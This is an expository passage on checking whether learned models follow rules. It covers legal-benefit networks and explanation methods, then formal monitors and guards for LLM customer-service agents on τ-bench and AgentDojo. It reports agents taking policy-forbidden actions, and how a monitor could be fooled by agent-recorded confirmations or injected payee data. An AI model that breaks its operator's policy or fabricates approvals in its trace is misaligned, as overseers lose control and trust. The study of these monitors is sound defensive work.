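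This lets us ask whether a network has a sound rationale. A system's rationale is the set of conditions its decisions actually depend on, and here it is sound if those conditions match the rules. In *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021) repeated Bench-Capon's study with modern software and developed a general test from it. They later applied two popular explanation methods, LIME and SHAP, to the same networks.

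### Six conditions for a hospital-visit benefit

The invented benefit pays pensioners' expenses for visiting their spouse in hospital. An applicant is eligible only if all six conditions hold:

1. The applicant is at least 60 (for a woman) or 65 (for a man).
2. The applicant has paid contributions in at least four of the last five years.
3. The applicant is the patient's spouse.
4. The applicant is not absent from the UK.
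5. The applicant has less than £3,000 in capital.
6. The applicant lives less than 50 miles from the hospital if the patient is an in-patient, or at least 50 miles away if the patient is an out-patient.

The last condition would be odd as policy, but Bench-Capon wanted conditions of varying difficulty. *Arguments, Rules and Cases in Law*, which he co-wrote with Steging, Renooij and others, ranks them by how hard they should be for a network. The spouse condition is the easiest because it depends on a single yes-or-no fact. The age condition is harder because its threshold depends on gender. The distance condition is the hardest because living 80 miles away counts for one applicant and against another.

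Twelve features describe each applicant. The data also include 52 random numbers per case, so the network has to learn which 12 of the 64 inputs matter.

### Refusals for one reason or for several

Half the cases in each dataset are eligible. The program that generates the data divides the ineligible cases into six equal groups and makes each group fail a different condition. In "type A" data, it fills in everything else at random, so most ineligible applicants fail several conditions, with an average of 4.1 in the 1993 data. In "type B" data, each ineligible applicant fails exactly one of the six conditions.

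With type A data, a network can classify almost all cases correctly without having learned all the rules. Suppose the program generates an applicant who is too young. A network that ignores age and distance will still correctly classify this applicant as ineligible unless the other four conditions all hold. The chance of meeting each condition is about 19% for contributions, 50% for being the spouse, 50% for being in the UK and 30% for capital, so the chance of meeting all four is about 1.4%. The same applies to applicants who live at the wrong distance. These two groups make up a third of the ineligible cases, so the network would be wrong in only about 0.2% of all cases. Bench-Capon had similarly shown in 1993 that four of the six conditions were enough to classify 98.95% of cases correctly.

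Type A data also contain few examples from which a network could learn the conditions it ignores. By the same arithmetic, a set of 2,400 cases contains only one or two applicants who are ineligible because of age alone, and about one because of distance alone. A type B set of the same size contains 200 of each.

### Testing one condition at a time

Steging and colleagues compare their test to unit testing, in which programmers check one component of a program using inputs for which they know the correct output. It has three steps:

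1. Measure the system's accuracy on ordinary cases, and continue only if it is high enough.
2. Use expert knowledge to build a test set for each condition of interest. Every case in the set meets all the other conditions, and only the features that decide this one vary.
3. Compare the system's answers with the rule.

One way to test the distance condition is to start with a woman of 70 who has paid all five contributions, is the patient's spouse, is in the UK and has £1,000. She meets the first five conditions, so whether she qualifies depends only on the type of patient and the distance.

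| Patient | Distance | Correct answer | Network that ignores the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-patient | 20 miles | Eligible | Eligible |
| In-patient | 80 miles | Not eligible | Eligible |
| Out-patient | 20 miles | Not eligible | Eligible |
| Out-patient | 80 miles | Eligible | Eligible |

A network that ignores the condition gets half of these cases right, even if it scores over 99% on type A data. The full test has 40,000 cases, 1,000 for each of 40 combinations of patient type and distance, with distances in steps of five miles. The age test has the same design, with ages in steps of five years.

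Like a monitor, this test uses only inputs and outputs, so it works on a black box. But the researchers construct revealing cases before anyone uses the system, rather than waiting for them to occur, as they would with a monitor.

### What the networks had learned

The researchers trained small networks with one, two or three layers of units between input and output, and the results were similar. These are the average accuracies of the networks with one such layer, over 50 repetitions:

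| Training data | Type A cases | Type B cases | Age test | Distance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A, 2,400 cases | 98.97% | 72.39% | 52.14% | 50.05% |
| Type B, 2,400 cases | 96.13% | 90.51% | 86.40% | 85.77% |
| Type A, 50,000 cases | 99.80% | 80.98% | 60.22% | 64.44% |
| Type B, 50,000 cases | 99.64% | 98.53% | 98.51% | 97.17% |

A program that refused everyone would score 57.5% on the age test and 50% on the distance test. The network trained on 2,400 type A cases did no better, although it classified 99% of ordinary cases correctly. The network trained on 50,000 type A cases classified 99.8% of ordinary cases correctly, but so would a classifier that ignored age and distance. The age and distance tests show that this network made some use of both conditions, but far from correctly.

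Training on type B data corrected most of the faults. With 2,400 cases, accuracy rose by about 35 percentage points on each dedicated test, and with 50,000 cases the network nearly matched the rules. However, the small type B set lowered accuracy on type A cases from 98.97% to 96.13%, which nearly quadrupled the errors. Choosing between the two small-data networks by accuracy on type A cases would therefore favour the one with the worse rationale.

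How much this matters depends on who applies. In their paper on explanations, Steging and colleagues call type A the more realistic data because its distribution is less controlled. But in the 2021 study they say that offices typically refuse a benefit because the applicant fails a single condition. That seems closer to real life, since few 25-year-olds who are not married to a patient would claim a pensioner's benefit for visiting a spouse. If so, 72% is a better estimate than 99% of how the first network would perform in practice.

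The networks could learn both conditions. When the researchers removed the irrelevant numbers and reduced the benefit to the age and distance conditions, networks of the same kind scored about 98% or more on both tests, even with type A training. In this version an applicant can fail at most two conditions, so many more training cases depend on age or distance alone.

The dedicated tests can also miss faults. Because the ages go up in steps of five, men and women should get different answers only at 60, so a network that used 60 for everyone would score 97.5% on the age test. Steging and colleagues therefore plotted the output against age for each gender. After training on 50,000 type B cases, the output changed at the correct ages, 60 for women and 65 for men. In 1993, even networks trained on type B data had switched at 45 and 50.

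Steging and colleagues found a similar gap with a real law, the Dutch rules on when someone must pay for damage they have caused. One requirement is that the act can be imputed to the person through fault, law or common opinion. Ten yes-or-no facts give 1,024 possible cases. Networks trained on 500 cases were right in 98% to 99% of ordinary cases and in 91% to 94% of cases in the imputability test. But the act can be imputed in 112 of that test's 128 cases, so a program that always imposed the duty to pay would score 87.5% on it.

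In the other 16 cases, the networks mostly predicted a duty that did not exist. Steging and colleagues report an error rate of 87.5% in these cases for the three-layer networks, but the average accuracy they report for the same networks, 91.45%, implies an error rate of no more than about 68%. The networks may again have erred because they had too few informative cases to learn from. A training set of 500 would contain only about four cases in which the lack of imputability is the only reason there is no duty to pay.

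### How LIME and SHAP measure importance

LIME and SHAP produce post-hoc explanations, which describe why a trained model gave a particular output. Both methods score each feature by how strongly it pushed the output towards "eligible" or "not eligible", and neither needs the rules.

Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME in 2016. It makes many altered copies of one case, runs the network on each, and fits a simple linear model to the results, in which copies closer to the original count more. The linear model's weights are the explanation. They used LIME to show that a classifier had mistaken a husky for a wolf because of snow in the background. But a linear model has only one weight per feature, so it cannot represent a rule under which distance helps some applicants and harms others.

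SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its members. The features are the members, and what they share is the difference between the network's output for this case and its average output. With n features, the value for feature i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every coalition S, meaning every group of features that excludes i. |S| is the number of features in the group, and v(S) is the network's average output when those features keep their values from this case and the others vary. The last bracket is therefore the change in this average when feature i is added to S. The fraction is the share of all possible feature orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With 64 features there are too many coalitions to try, so software estimates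 the sum.

The distance condition is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose the applicants meet the other five conditions and the four combinations of patient type and distance are equally common. One network follows the rule and another is faulty. An output of 1 means "eligible", 0 means "not eligible", and 0.5 means "undecided".

| Patient and distance | Sound network | Faulty network |
|---|---|---|
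| In-patient, 20 miles | 1 | 0 |
| In-patient, 80 miles | 0 | 0.5 |
| Out-patient, 20 miles | 0 | 0.5 |
| Out-patient, 80 miles | 1 | 1 |

Both networks have an average output of 0.5, and both correctly accept the applicant who lives 80 miles from an out-patient. Two features can join in two orders, each with a weight of ½. In the sound network, fixing the patient type first leaves the average at 0.5, because the output is 0 at 20 miles and 1 at 80. If the distance is already fixed, fixing the patient type raises the output from 0.5 to 1. The value for patient type is therefore

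½ × (0.5 − 0.5) + ½ × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25

In the faulty network, fixing the patient type raises the output from 0.5 to 0.75 if it comes first and from 0.75 to 1 if it comes second:

½ × (0.75 − 0.5) + ½ × (1 − 0.75) = 0.25

The value for distance is also 0.25 in both networks. The two explanations are identical, yet the faulty network would refuse the applicant who lives 20 miles from an in-patient. Averaging over all four cases does not distinguish the networks either, because every value is either 0.25 or −0.25.

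### What the explanations showed

In *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij first explained a single decision by the network trained on 50,000 type A cases. The applicant was a woman of 84 with £1,569 who lived 74 miles from an out-patient and had missed one contribution. The network correctly accepted her. LIME and SHAP gave most of the relevant features a high impact, and only the missed contribution counted noticeably against her. Gender had little impact, as it should at 84, but patient type and distance also had little impact, even though they are relevant.

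The researchers then averaged the SHAP values over 500 type A cases for each network. They also examined ten LIME explanations for each combination of network and training data, and these explanations did not contradict the SHAP results.

| Training data | Relevant features with low average impact | Age test | Distance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A, 2,400 cases | Gender, patient type, distance | 52% | 50% |
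| Type B, 2,400 cases | Gender, age | 86% | 86% |
| Type A, 50,000 cases | Gender | 60% | 64% |
| Type B, 50,000 cases | Gender, though above the irrelevant numbers | 99% | 97% |

SHAP values revealed the fault in the first network but not in the third, which gave patient type and distance a high impact but used them wrongly. The third network looks at least as sound as the second by its SHAP values, but it scored more than 20 points lower on both dedicated tests. The low impact of gender is hard to interpret in any of the networks, because gender affects the answer only for applicants aged 60 to 64, so even a network that had learned the rule perfectly would give it little weight.

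Steging and colleagues conclude that neither high accuracy nor an acceptable explanation guarantees a sound rationale, because it is possible "to know what is important without knowing why".

### How far the conclusion holds

The calculation with two networks supports this conclusion, since a list of important features leaves out how the network combines them, but it does not show that every explanation method would fail. Shapley values can be extended to pairs of features by measuring how much the two features' joint effect on the output exceeds the sum of their separate effects. For the applicant 80 miles from an out-patient, the result is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5 in the sound network and 1 − 0.75 − 0.75 + 0.5 = 0 in the faulty one. Steging and colleagues reported only single features, so their results do not show whether pairs would have exposed the fault in the trained networks.

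The explanation for the 84-year-old woman also contained a clue. Patient type and distance had little impact, although her eligibility depends on the distance condition. This was the same network whose average values looked sound. Producing the explanations did not require the rules, but only someone who knew from the rules which features should matter would recognise the low impact as a fault.

The dedicated tests require much more knowledge, because people must know all the conditions to build a case that meets every one but one. Anyone who knows all the conditions could write a short program that decides every application without error. Steging and colleagues acknowledge in a later paper that a structured model of the rules would outperform the networks in their experiments. The artificial domain is therefore useful mainly for finding out what accuracy and explanations can fail to reveal.

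A weaker test needs only one rule. A benefit office that was sure only of the age condition could take the files of successful applicants, change each age to 30 and check that the network now rejects them all. This would detect a network that ignores age, but not one that rejects eligible applicants.

The explanations also have the advantage of not requiring the rules. Even for the network trained on 2,400 type A cases, SHAP ranked most of the 12 relevant features above the 52 irrelevant ones. Where nobody has written the rules down, experts can use such a ranking to decide which conditions to test. The researchers built dedicated tests for only two of the six conditions, the ones that had caused trouble in 1993. If a network had learned the contributions rule incorrectly, neither test would have shown it.

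Other learning methods did have trouble with that rule. Steging, Renooij and colleagues describe a program from 2003 that learned defeasible rules from Bench-Capon's data. Its rules were highly accurate but did not mention contributions. People could see this omission by reading the rules, without test cases or feature values. In another project, an expert explained to the learning program why it had misclassified certain cases. After six explanations, the learned rules were very accurate, and their only flaw was a slightly wrong distance threshold.

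All these results come from data that *Technical Report on the Learning of Case Relevance in Case-Based Reasoning* (2023) calls simulated and not based on natural distributions. The experiments show that a network can be 99% accurate and still ignore a rule, but not how often this happens with real records.

### Court cases and language models

Later work moved closer to real law. In *Improving Rationales with Small, Inconsistent and Incomplete Data* (2023), Steging, Renooij and Verheij generated cases from legal experts' model of Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the right to a fair trial. The network had to predict from 32 yes-or-no facts whether the article had been violated. In the model, a violation requires all five legal issues to be true. They also added a fourth step to their method, retraining the network on data tailored to the weaknesses they had found.

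The researchers scored the networks with the Matthews correlation coefficient, scaled from −100 to 100, where 0 means guessing. The original network scored 99.5 on ordinary cases but 93 and 95 on the two most complex issues. Training on tailored data, in which every case without a violation failed on exactly one issue, raised those two scores to 98 and 99 and the score on ordinary cases to 99.9. They then introduced errors by reversing some of the facts in the training data. The tailored data still gave better results on ordinary cases as long as fewer than about 30% of the facts were wrong.

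These experiments still relied on a known correct answer for every case, which real court records may not provide. In *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law*, Steging and Zbiegień (2025) point out that most judgments of the European Court of Human Rights come from a Chamber of seven judges. Only a few cases reach the Grand Chamber of 17, which may decide differently. If a case never went there, nobody knows what the Grand Chamber would have decided.

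They trained language models on the texts of real cases, treating the Chamber judgments in nine ways. On 34 later Grand Chamber cases, models that took these judgments as correct scored −5, while models trained only on Grand Chamber cases scored 19. On 871 later Chamber cases, the same models scored 14 and 0 respectively. Which model looks better can therefore depend on whose decision counts as correct. With so few Grand Chamber cases, the scores also varied widely between training sets.

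To test chatbots, the researchers again generated cases with known answers. In *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2025) wrote puzzles about witnesses, whom the reader should believe unless someone testifies that they are lying. Alice says that the train is late, Bob says that Alice is lying, Charlie says that Bob is lying, and so on. The reader should believe Alice if and only if the number of witnesses is odd.

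GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, solved 72% of the chains with up to 25 witnesses. It did well when the number was odd but poorly when it was even and at least four, because it tended to treat the first witness as truthful whatever the others said. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, solved all 75 chains that the researchers gave it.

In harder puzzles, several witnesses could accuse Alice directly, and the correct answer was "no" in 91% of cases. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the six models tested on the full set, answered 87% correctly, less than a program that always answered "no" would. The researchers ran o1-preview only on 262 puzzles that GPT-4o or Claude had got wrong, and it solved 92% of them. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the scores are out of date, but the researchers can generate new puzzles of any length to test the replacements.

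## Language-model agents held to a written company policy

A language-model agent can take actions as well as write answers, because its developers connect the model to tools, which are functions in other software. The model runs a tool by writing its name and some arguments. An airline's service agent might have tools for finding a customer, looking up a booking and cancelling it. The airline also gives the model a written policy to follow. Some tools carry out any correctly formed call, even one the policy forbids, so the only safeguard for those tools is the model's own reading of the policy.

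Tool calls are easy to monitor because they contain facts in nearly the form that rules use. A call to cancel a booking includes the action's name and the booking number, so the labeller has little to interpret. The customer's statements in conversation are much harder to use.

### A rule about cancelling, tested on two traces

Suppose the agent may cancel a booking only after looking it up. The trace is the numbered list of its tool calls, and the rule is:

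∀t ∀b [cancel(b, t) → ∃t′ (t′ < t ∧ lookup(b, t′))]

Here cancel(b, t) means call number t cancels booking b. The agent must look up a booking before cancelling it.

| Call | First trace | Second trace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find the customer | Find the customer |
| 2 | Look up booking A17 | Look up booking A17 |
| 3 | Cancel booking A17 | Cancel booking B42 |

In each trace, only call 3 is a cancellation. In the first trace, b is A17, and call 2 looked up A17, so the formula is true. In the second trace, b is B42, which neither earlier call looked up, so the formula is false. Both traces would satisfy a looser rule that required only some earlier lookup, not necessarily of b.

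A monitor can decide this before the cancellation takes effect, by evaluating the formula with the proposed call added to the trace.

The rule does not require the agent to act on what it reads, so if the lookup shows a fare that the policy forbids cancelling, the agent can cancel it anyway and still comply. To prevent this, the rule needs a condition on what an earlier call returned. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the agent may cancel a booking only after a call has confirmed that none of its flights have been flown.

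### Three designs

AgentSpec, which Wang, Poskitt and Sun introduced in 2025, is a language for rules with three parts: a trigger, a predicate and an enforcement. For the airline, the trigger could be that the agent is about to cancel a booking, the predicate that it has not looked the booking up, and the enforcement that the program refuses the call. According to *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026), typical rules in such systems inspect the pending call and at most a flag set earlier in the session. With a single flag for "a lookup has taken place", the second trace would pass. Developers can write extra code to track more history, but they have to get it right for each application.

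*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) describes ShieldAgent, by Chen, Kang and Li, as a system that compiles the policy document into a probabilistic rule circuit and verifies sequences of actions against it. In a probabilistic design, evidence about a rule can change the estimated probability that an action is acceptable without settling whether it is. This could help with a clause about "genuine hardship", much as the Bayesian network helped with a doubtful diagnosis. It helps less with the lookup rule, which the agent has either broken or not. Someone also still has to choose the probability at which the system intervenes.

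AGENT-C, the third design, keeps the rules strict and checks them while the model is producing its call. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, published it in December 2025. Developers write rules with operators such as Before and After, and AGENT-C translates them into first-order logic, the kind of logic used in the formula above. It then handles each call as follows:

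1. The model writes the tool's name and arguments.
2. AGENT-C fetches any further facts the rules need from the company's database, such as which customer an order belongs to.
3. It adds the call to the trace and uses a solver to find out whether any continuation of that trace would satisfy all the rules.
4. If the solver finds one, the call goes ahead. Otherwise AGENT-C discards the call and has the model try again. After a fixed number of failures it records an error message, which the model sees at its next turn.

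When AGENT-C has access to a model's internal probabilities, it can go back to an earlier point in the call and continue from there. It checks the type of each argument as the model writes it, but the solver checks the policy only once the call is complete. Most commercial models do not provide these probabilities, so AGENT-C has to discard the whole response and prompt the model again. Both methods prevent forbidden calls from taking effect. In a comparison on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, both complied in every task, but going back within the call raised success on retail tasks from 36.5% to 42.1% and reduced the text generated per turn by 40%.

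Step 3 is less strict than a shield because it requires only one possible continuation that complies, even if the environment could prevent it. Suppose the policy requires a refund after every cancellation. AGENT-C would allow a cancellation while the payment system is down, because a refund could still follow. If the agent then tried to finish without the refund, AGENT-C would mark the session as ending in error. Its proof of compliance would not cover that session, because it applies only to sessions that end normally.

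### What 100% conformance means

Kamath and colleagues tested AGENT-C on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks with 115 retail and 50 airline cases. Each domain has a written policy, and another language model plays the customer. They ran each test three times and compared AGENT-C with an unguarded agent, AgentSpec, and DynaGuard, a language model that judges each call against the policy text. In the table, "complied" means the agent kept to the policy, and "succeeded" means it also completed the task.

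| Agent's model | Guard | Retail: complied | Retail: succeeded | Airline: complied | Airline: succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | None | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | AGENT-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | 93.0% | 76.5% | 70.0% | 42.0% |
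| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | AGENT-C | 100% | 80.5% | 100% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5 | None | 91.9% | 71.0% | 71.3% | 38.0% |
| GPT-5 | AGENT-C | 100% | 73.6% | 100% | 42.8% |

The researchers also wrote 17 tasks per domain in which the customer wants something the policy forbids. Without a guard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the forbidden action in 29% of the retail tasks. With AGENT-C, no model did so in either domain. But AGENT-C also increased the average time for ordinary tasks with Qwen3-32B from 333 to 480 seconds.

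AGENT-C blocks every call that breaks its formal rules, so any test against those same rules should score at or near 100%. The 100% result therefore mainly confirms that the software matches the proof. Whether the agent followed the airline's or the shop's actual policy depends on how well that policy was translated into formal rules, and one of the printed rules shows how the two can differ. The retail policy allows a refund only to the original payment method or to an existing gift card in the customer's account. Kamath and colleagues' formula for this accepts any payment method whose identifier contains the words "gift card", though they call it a faithful translation. Unless another rule or the tool itself checked who owned the card, a refund to a stranger's gift card would count as compliant.

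The success rates are more informative, because blocking calls could easily have prevented agents from finishing. DynaGuard appears to have had this effect in retail, where Qwen3-32B succeeded less often with it than with no guard. AGENT-C raised success for every model in the table, though AgentSpec did slightly better with Qwen3-32B on the airline tasks. AgentSpec's lower compliance may partly reflect how Kamath and colleagues encoded the policy, since they wrote its rules themselves. They also did not test AgentSpec with Claude or GPT-5, arguing that it cannot guarantee conformance.

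### Checking the plan first, and keeping track of open duties

When an agent is blocked partway through a task, the steps it has already taken may leave it no other way to finish. For example, an agent that cancels a customer's old booking before finding that the policy forbids the new one cannot easily undo the cancellation. Soteria, which He and colleagues presented in November 2026, therefore checks the whole plan before the agent uses any tool.

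The language model writes the plan as a graph in which each step is a tool call and each branch has a condition. In one example, the plan looks up a booking, calculates its age, and cancels it if it is at most 24 hours old. The policy also requires the agent to check that no flight in the booking has been flown. A program called Dafny examines every path through the plan, finds one that reaches the cancellation without this check, and rejects the plan. The model then has to repair it. Dafny also tests whether every call meets the tool's requirements and whether the plan can get stuck.

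The model may still not follow a correct plan, and sometimes it cannot produce a fully verified one in the allowed number of attempts, so Soteria also checks each call just before it runs. If it blocks a call, the model can consult the plan for the remaining steps. On 207 tasks from three benchmarks, agents using four models never broke the formal rules, while the best alternative reached 93% compliance. Task success was 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points higher than with the best alternative. Part of this gain may come from having a good list of next steps rather than from the proof.

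Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo introduced ContrAgent in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (September 2026). It changes how a monitor assigns responsibility. Each contract has an assumption about the agent's surroundings and a guarantee that the agent must keep if the assumption holds. For refunds, the assumption might be that the policy service supplies valid authorisation, and the guarantee might be that the agent stays within the authorised limit. If the service fails, the monitor reports a failed assumption rather than a fault by the agent.

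Like the restraining bolts, the contracts use temporal logic for finite traces. ContrAgent turns each contract into an automaton that can both block calls in a live session and score a recording. The contract that requires a refund after a cancellation stays "active" until the refund arrives and becomes "fail" if the session ends without one. As with the rule that the tank's valve must eventually open, the live monitor cannot enforce this duty by blocking calls. Xiao and colleagues found ContrAgent competitive with model judges and other guards on four benchmarks, and its live checks were orders of magnitude faster.

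### Simple checks that raised task success

In July 2026, Reddy, Challaram and Basu described much simpler checks in *Reason Less, Verify More*. They wrote four short programs, called gates, for the airline tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Before the agent changes anything, a gate reads the proposed call and the current database, then either allows the call or rejects it with a reason. No gate uses a language model or the benchmark's answer key.

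The airline's tools in this benchmark do not enforce the policy. With gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, 78% of the failures left the database wrong without any tool reporting an error, so both the agent and someone reading the conversation could have missed them.

Over 250 runs, the gates raised success from 29.6% to 42.0%. A repeat with new random seeds and 750 runs gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The agent also became more consistent, and its chance of succeeding in all five attempts at a task rose from 8% to 26%. Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks in which a gate blocked something, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. In the other 24 tasks it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be chance. With the stronger GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but Reddy and colleagues did not repeat that test and treat it only as suggestive.

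One of the four gates enforces a general version of the lookup rule by blocking changes to any record the agent has not read in the session. The researchers audited the gates by comparing each blocked call with the benchmark's reference solution, and counted a block as correct if the reference solution did not make that change.

| Gate | Calls blocked | Correct blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Booking must be eligible for cancellation | 161 | 161 (100%) |
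| Agent must have read the record | 90 | 70 (78%) |
| Baggage changes must match the allowance | 42 | 2 (5%) |
| Number of passengers must not change | 9 | 9 (100%) |

The audit may overstate how often the lookup rule blocks agents wrongly. If an agent attempts the right change without having read the record, the gate correctly applies its rule, but the audit counts the block as false. Even so, the rule did not help agents finish their tasks, and success rose slightly when the researchers removed it. Success fell only when they removed the eligibility gate. For this airline, checking that the fare, timing and insurance allowed a cancellation mattered more than checking that the agent had read the record.

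The eligibility gate also protects against customers who give false information, because it takes the facts from the database. In one task, the customer misleads the agent to get a forbidden cancellation. Agents with the gates succeeded in all 16 runs, while agents without them succeeded in at most one.

A gate cannot make the agent find a better course of action. In another task, the agent kept getting the same rejection and failed all five times. Reddy and colleagues wrote the gates and tested them on the same set of tasks, and they did not test whether a more forceful prompt would have worked as well. The reason given with each rejection may also have helped the agent, apart from the block itself.

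### Evaluators that disagree, and gates without a clear effect

In November 2026, Im reported a less encouraging result from the same benchmark. Two OpenAI models, gpt-4.1-mini and gpt-4.1, handled 50 airline and 40 retail tasks with and without gates, for a total of 2,160 episodes. Im scored every episode in several ways. Native scoring, the benchmark's own method, compares the final database and the required actions with an answer key. A language-model judge reads the conversation and returns pass or fail. A simple rule checks only whether the task required a database change and whether the agent made one.

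The first judge, also gpt-4.1-mini, gave the same verdict both times in 98.2% of episodes, but agreed with native scoring in only 56.2%. It passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that native scoring marked as failures.

Two people labelled 120 episodes to find out which method was right. They judged 55 fully correct and found 11 in which the agent had made a forbidden change. Im also gave these episodes to a newer reasoning model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The judges read the full conversations in this comparison.

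| Evaluator | Agreement with people on whether the task was done correctly | Forbidden changes passed, of 11 | Correct episodes failed, of 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini as judge | 60% | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol as judge | 74% | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy text | 58% | 0 | 40 |
| Rule check | 77% | 0 | 2 |
| Native scoring | 82% | 0 | 9 |

The stronger judge became far stricter when given the policy and marked most of the correct episodes as failures. The rule check did well without a model, but its perfect score on forbidden changes follows from the definitions. Im counted an episode among the 11 only if the agent had made a change that the task did not call for, which is what the rule check detects. The check also needs to know in advance whether each task calls for a change, which the judges did not know. It missed 29 of the 53 episodes in which people thought the agent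 had wrongly made or withheld a change. In most of those 29, the agent was right to make a change but got its content or timing wrong.

Without gates, agents made forbidden changes in 19.3% of airline episodes and 0.8% of retail episodes. The full set of gates did not significantly reduce these rates for either model in either domain. For gpt-4.1 in retail, the gates seemed to make decisions worse. In 17 pairs of runs, only the agent without gates decided correctly whether to make a change, and in 4 pairs only the agent with gates did, but this difference was not significant after correction for the number of tests.

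Several differences could explain why Reddy and colleagues found a clear benefit and Im did not. The most important is probably the checker. Reddy and colleagues' July study used a program that read the database, whereas Im's November study used gpt-4.1-mini, which read the policy and a shortened version of the conversation. This version kept the first 800 characters of each of the last 20 messages, and if it was still too long, it was cut to the last 8 messages. In one episode, a customer wanted a legitimate change to a pending order. The word "pending" was at character 950 of the tool's reply, so it was cut off, and the checker rejected the change five times and ended the session. In another, the shortened version had dropped the messages in which the customer proved their identity. In retail, 59% of replies exceeded 800 characters, compared with 28% in airline, which fits the worse results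 in retail. However, Im traced the fault only in individual episodes and did not correct it and rerun the test.

The studies also measured different things. Reddy and colleagues counted completed tasks, while Im counted forbidden changes in tasks that called for no change. Im had 150 airline runs per model with the full gates, compared with 250 and then 750 in the July study, so a moderate effect would have been harder to detect in Im's study. The closest match to the July test is gpt-4.1-mini on the airline tasks, where the results tend in the same direction, with 11 forbidden changes that occurred only without the gates and 4 that occurred only with them.

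The two studies largely agree on retail tasks. The retail tools already reject many forbidden calls. When Reddy and colleagues added gates on eight retail tasks, the success rate went from 62.5% to 57.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. A direct test would run the same agent on the same airline tasks with each kind of checker and give the language model the full record.

### What the trace has to contain

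Im's checker lacked facts that were in the record, but in other cases nobody recorded the facts at all. Kekatos and colleagues examined this problem in October 2026 by running a monitor over recorded sessions from AgentDojo, STAC and R-Judge, three collections made for research on agent security. They did not run any agents, so their figures show what a monitor would have flagged, not how an agent would have reacted.

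The rules are written in a temporal logic that can express time limits, such as "within 24 hours", and conditions on data, such as "this payee". Five general rules require an approval before any risky action, such as a deletion or a payment. A more specific rule for banking, tried next, flags a payment only if the payee does not appear in earlier account data.

| Recorded sessions | Rule | Harmful sessions flagged | Harmless sessions flagged |
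|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Approval before risky actions | 70.1% | 29.3% |
| STAC | Approval before risky actions | 71.8% | None in the collection |
| R-Judge | Approval before risky actions | 23.6% | 16.3% |
| AgentDojo, banking only | Approval before payments | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| AgentDojo, banking only | Payee must be known | 70.0% | 24.0% |

The AgentDojo figures are for sessions with GPT-4o, and the harmful sessions are those in which an attack succeeded. A monitor that flags 29% of harmless sessions could select cases for people to review, but it would block too much legitimate work if it acted on its own.

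The general rules did badly because the traces contain almost no approvals. None of the 6,899 AgentDojo sessions has one, since the user gives a single instruction at the start and has no chance to approve anything later. The exception for approved actions therefore never applies, so the rule flags every risky action and gives the same verdicts as a list of forbidden words would. None of the three collections records the time of each action, so they can't be used to test rules with time limits.

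The rule about payees did better because the traces do contain the payee's account number. Only 25 harmless banking sessions were available for GPT-4o, but the result held across all the models in the collection, where the specific rule removed 75 false alarms in 700 harmless sessions and added none. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that the value of formal monitoring depends as much on what the trace records as on what the rule language can express.

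The record also has to be trustworthy. If outsiders can write text that later appears in the trace, they may be able to make an unfamiliar payee look familiar. To prevent this, the researchers counted a payee as known only if it appeared in the result of a lookup the agent itself had made. In their tests, this stopped the deception without changing the detection or false-alarm rates, though it would not help if someone had tampered with the lookup tool.

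Customer service is a better setting for approvals. Kekatos and colleagues examined 1,980 recorded τ-bench conversations and found that in 52.5% of them the customer had explicitly agreed before the agent made a change. But customers agree in ordinary sentences, which a formal rule cannot use until they are converted into a recorded fact. Kamath and colleagues gave the agent an extra tool that records the customer's confirmation. Because the agent decides when to call it, the trace could contain a confirmation that the customer never gave. The monitor would then be relying on a false report, like a shield that relied on the remote assistant who reported no active school bus.

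Tool names can also mislead a monitor. Kekatos and colleagues sorted tools into classes such as "payment" by looking for keywords in their names, and the results matched a person's classification for 47 of 54 tools. An early version treated the letters "ack" as a sign of approval, which also matched tools for the messaging service Slack. Correcting this and a similar error raised detection in AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1%. Developers could avoid some of these problems by recording more about each call as it happens. The researchers propose twelve fields, including the time, an approval number, and the state of the data before and after the action.

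### Turning policy prose into rules

Someone still has to turn the policy text into formulas. Companies may have long policies and nobody who writes formal logic, so several research groups use language models to draft them.

Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 translate the retail policy into AGENT-C's language. The generated rules differed from the handwritten ones mainly by adding checks that rules for other tools already covered. Qwen3-8B achieved full compliance and 42.1% success with both sets. The generated rules were therefore usable on those tasks, but the test does not measure the translation's error rate, because a wrong rule changes the result only if some task involves it. To measure that rate, experts would have to compare each rule with its clause and count the clauses the model missed or distorted.

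He and colleagues use a model only to write the first draft of the rules. People then inspect every generated rule and write the missing ones by hand. They also go through the policy clause by clause to make sure each enforceable rule about changing data has at least one formula. Soteria's later proofs depend on this step, since Dafny can prove that a plan satisfies the formulas but not that the formulas match the policy.

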